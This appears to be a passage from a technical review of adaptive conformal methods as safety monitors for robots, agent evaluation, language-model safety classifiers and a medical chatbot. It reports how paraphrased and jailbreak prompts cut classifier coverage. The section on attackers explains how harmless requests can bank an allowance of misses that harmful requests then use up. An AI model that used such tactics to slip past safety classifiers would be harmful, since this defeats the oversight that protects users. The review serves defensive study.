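| Scenario | Task policy alone | Fixed safety threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
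| First car, as in training | 15.0 of 603 | 1.2 of 604 | 0.0 of 605 |
| First car, speed disturbed | 15.2 of 603 | 3.8 of 608 | 2.0 of 605 |
| First car, steering disturbed | 19.9 of 605 | 4.8 of 606 | 1.7 of 608 |
| First car, both disturbed | 17.8 of 607 | 3.4 of 599 | 2.4 of 612 |
| Second car | 287.2 of 1,000 | 140.1 of 1,000 | 19.9 of 1,000 |

ACoFi had the fewest violations in every scenario. Its violation rate was at most 0.4% for the first car, against a target of α = 0.2, and 2.0% for the second, against a target of α = 0.1. These rates are so far below what the theorem allows that the theorem explains little of this performance. The second car also reached only 0.8 goals per run with ACoFi, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with the task policy alone. Because the neural network's own output determined which states counted as unsafe, the violation counts could miss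 dangers that the network failed to detect.

### When the safety estimate is wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model, a neural network that predicts how a robot's situation will change after an action, and learned safety values from its predictions. They then added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's score, which compares two estimates that both rely on the same faulty model, stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, and the car hit an obstacle. Each zero counted as a covered step, so average coverage was improving as the car approached the obstacle.

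Cao and Bansal's method instead measures the distance between the predicted state and the state inferred from the next observation. ACI uses these distances to set the radius of a region around the next predicted state. The filter finds the lowest safety value in that region and switches to the backup policy if the value is too low.

A whole-space region would make the search meaningless, so they limit the radius to q_max, which they set from recorded trajectories. For each trajectory, they find the distance exceeded on only a share α_traj of its steps, and q_max is the 1 − α_cal quantile of these distances. For a new trajectory exchangeable with the recorded ones, the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

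α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT),

where λ is now the step size of ACI. The limit on the radius therefore replaces an assumption-free guarantee with one that requires exchangeable trajectories.

With the settings used on a real robot arm (α = 0.2, α_traj = α_cal = 0.25 and λ = 0.05), the guarantee allows the model's prediction error to exceed the radius on up to 56% of the steps in a 150-step run. The sharper one-sided cap on ACI's misses would lower this to about 48%, but either bound holds with a probability of only 75%. Both bounds limit prediction errors rather than accidents, and Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They also say that exchangeability can fail if the recorded trajectories contain no recovery actions.

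The experiments support the method more strongly than the theorem does. In the hardware tests, the robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The tests replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each of four filters in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in total. When the model received delayed camera images, the new method rescued twice as many failed runs as the best competing filter.

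In a simulated task of moving a globe past a vase, a filter called UNISafe had the fewest failures after the world model became less accurate, but it often stalled. The new method also left more tasks unfinished than before. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than a failure because it leaves the system intact, whereas a failure is irreversible.

### Forecasting the scores of AI agents

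*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) uses conformal methods to forecast the scores of 50 AI agents, with a target coverage of 80%. Its platform computes a composite score every hour from benchmark results, adoption, public sentiment and software activity. After the release of a new version of one agent, ACI widened the intervals by 35%, then narrowed them again over 48 hours. In stable periods, its intervals were 8% wider than those of split conformal prediction.

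Misses here are recoverable, and the outcome is always available because the platform computes the score itself. But an interval for this score gives no information about whether an agent will take a harmful action. Gao and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the score might also indicate uncertainty about behaviour, but they leave testing this to future work.

Forecasts for the next 24 hours also delay feedback by 24 steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the usual cap of 21 excess misses would rise to about 41, because up to 24 intervals can miss before ACI receives feedback on the first. Unbounded shifts may keep average coverage from converging in the threshold form but not in ACI itself, although Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of ACI.

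Coverage also varied between agents. Under split conformal prediction, 15 volatile agents had average coverage of only 64.6%. Calibrating them separately raised this to 80.4% but made their intervals 22% wider. The published averages are not quite consistent. If the other 35 agents averaged about 80%, as reported, the overall average would be about 75%, not the stated 80.4%. Even so, the overall average is a poor guide for someone choosing one of the volatile agents.

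### Safety classifiers and missing outcomes

A safety classifier labels requests to a language model, or the model's responses, as safe or unsafe. A conformal version can return one label, both or neither, and the service can send every case that doesn't get exactly one label to a human reviewer. This is a better fallback than most robots have, but ACI also requires the correct label after each decision.

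*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that such labels typically do not arrive in real time. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the operator may find out only days or weeks later. Leong leaves ACI to future work and studies what a service can do without new labels. One component monitors the distribution of the classifier's scores for changes. After an alarm, a second component reweights the old calibration data to resemble the new traffic.

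The table shows coverage on harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased, with a target of 90%.

| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Reweighting made almost no difference for three of the four classifiers. The algorithm could separate old and new prompts perfectly in the classifiers' high-dimensional internal representations, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight. On another shift, made up of real jailbreak prompts, reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong stresses that the procedure has no coverage guarantee. The test was unusually severe, because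 the calibration set held only harmless prompts and every prompt after the shift was harmful.

Random audits could make ACI usable. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day, labels a random 1% of them correctly and without delay, and updates the working level only on those. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the audited requests have at most 21 misses beyond the 10% target. Because the selection is random, the expected excess over all requests is at most 21/0.01 = 2,100. If a shift made every informative set miss, the service would need about 2,300 requests, or five and a half hours, to collect the 23 audited misses that force a whole-space set. A one-day delay in labels would add another 10,000 requests.

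Even when labels arrive promptly, an average may not match what the operator has promised. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) considers operators who commit to a minimum probability that the system's final verdict agrees with a written safety policy. It treats this commitment as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system will avoid unacceptable outcomes. The probability changes as the traffic changes, so a correct average over the past year does not show that it is high enough today.

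### A limit on errors among released answers

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a medical chatbot's released answers to be failures. An automatic checker tests each answer before release, so outcomes are known immediately. The limit applies at all times, so a cluster of failures in the first thousand answers would already breach the contract. Khosravi and Huo therefore reject long-run averages for this purpose.

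The contract also uses a different denominator from ACI. If the chatbot drafts 1,000 answers and releases 500, of which 50 fail, the failures are 5% of all drafts but 10% of released answers.

Their method tests 15 confidence thresholds for releasing an answer. For each threshold, it keeps an imaginary betting account that grows when an answer above the threshold passes the check and shrinks when one fails. If the true failure rate is above the allowed limit, the account is unlikely ever to become large, so the method approves a threshold once its account reaches a set level. It then releases answers using the lowest approved threshold. With a 5% limit on the failure rate and at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving a threshold, the method would need about 240 passes in a row before its first release, even with the largest permitted bets.

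The theorem bounds the failure rate among released answers at all times simultaneously, with high probability and up to a margin that shrinks as more answers are released. It assumes that failure rates fall as confidence rises and that the failure rates behind each approval do not drift too much. This protection at every moment is stronger than ACI's, but it requires assumptions that ACI does not.

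Khosravi and Huo tested ten methods on 160 streams of medical and mathematical questions in deliberately difficult orders. ACI's failure rate exceeded the limit at some point in 135 streams, while the new method's never did. But the new method released no answers in nine of the 16 settings, despite the paper's claim that it avoids such refusals everywhere. In four experiments where the model continued to learn during use, the new method stayed within the limit throughout and released at least 52% of answers. ACI released at least 91% but stayed within the limit in only one of the four. Exceeding the limit is consistent with ACI's theorem, since a method that aims at an average of exactly α will often be slightly above it.

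### Costly cases and attackers

A long-run average gives every miss the same weight, even if some do much more damage. If 1% of requests are harmful, a classifier that labels every request as safe has a miss rate of 1%, so it would meet a 1% target while letting every harmful request through.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in per-step validity. A model that has memorised 90% of cases can reach 90% coverage and still miss every unfamiliar one. The proposed remedy uses a second model to predict where the first will fail, so that cases with low and high predicted reliability can be calibrated separately. This requires some labelled data from the new population.

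For safety classifiers, the operator could keep a separate working level for harmful requests and update it only when an audit finds one. Summing those updates gives an upper bound on the miss rate among audited harmful requests. But harmful requests may be rare, and the bound is looser when there are fewer of them. If 100,000 audited requests include 1,000 harmful ones, a 10% target with γ = 0.005 guarantees a miss rate of at most 12.1% among them. After the first 100 harmful requests, the guarantee would allow 31 misses.

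A miss can also do serious harm when AI systems act on their own. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes guardrails as a last line of defence for agents that read private data and use tools. ACI would count each guardrail error as one miss, even though wrongly allowing an agent to send a confidential file can be irreversible, while wrongly blocking a harmless step usually causes only a delay.

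An attacker can exploit ACI's long-run guarantee by sending harmless requests to build up an allowance for misses, then using it on harmful ones. After 1,000 covered requests, 134 harmful ones in a row could get through. The guarantee would still hold because the harmless requests count toward the average. Lowering the target miss rate makes the attack harder, since each extra miss requires 99 harmless requests at α = 0.01, compared with nine at α = 0.1.

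Keeping the working level at or below α limits a burst to 23 misses, but an attacker could repeat it after about 207 covered requests. The attacker might also cause misses to force whole-space sets and overwhelm the reviewers with other users' requests. Separate working levels for each account would prevent this, but each new account would allow up to 21 excess misses of its own.

### The case for a guarantee without assumptions

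Defenders of long-run guarantees can reply that per-step validity offers no protection once its assumption fails. After the tariff change, the operator's fixed 90% interval covered only 45% of outcomes, or about 550 misses in 1,000 days. ACI would have had at most 121 misses, a bound that is less impressive than a 90% probability of coverage every day but would have held after the change.

Exchangeability almost certainly fails in control problems, because a robot's next state depends on its last action. The same problem arises when attackers or users react to a system's decisions. A guarantee on long-run average coverage that makes no assumptions about the data still holds in all these cases. An auditor can also check the average from the records, which isn't possible for the probability of a miss on a particular day.

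The updates can also be useful beyond the guarantee, since early violations make a filter such as ACoFi more cautious. An operator can combine a long-run limit with other safeguards. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that high-stakes uses need both evidence of reliability and continual monitoring after deployment to detect unsafe behaviour quickly.

The case for relying on long-run coverage is most convincing when total harm is the sum of the harm at each step and a safe fallback exists, such as extra reserve or a human reviewer. It is weaker for a car that is already too close to an obstacle, because the car may have no safe action left.
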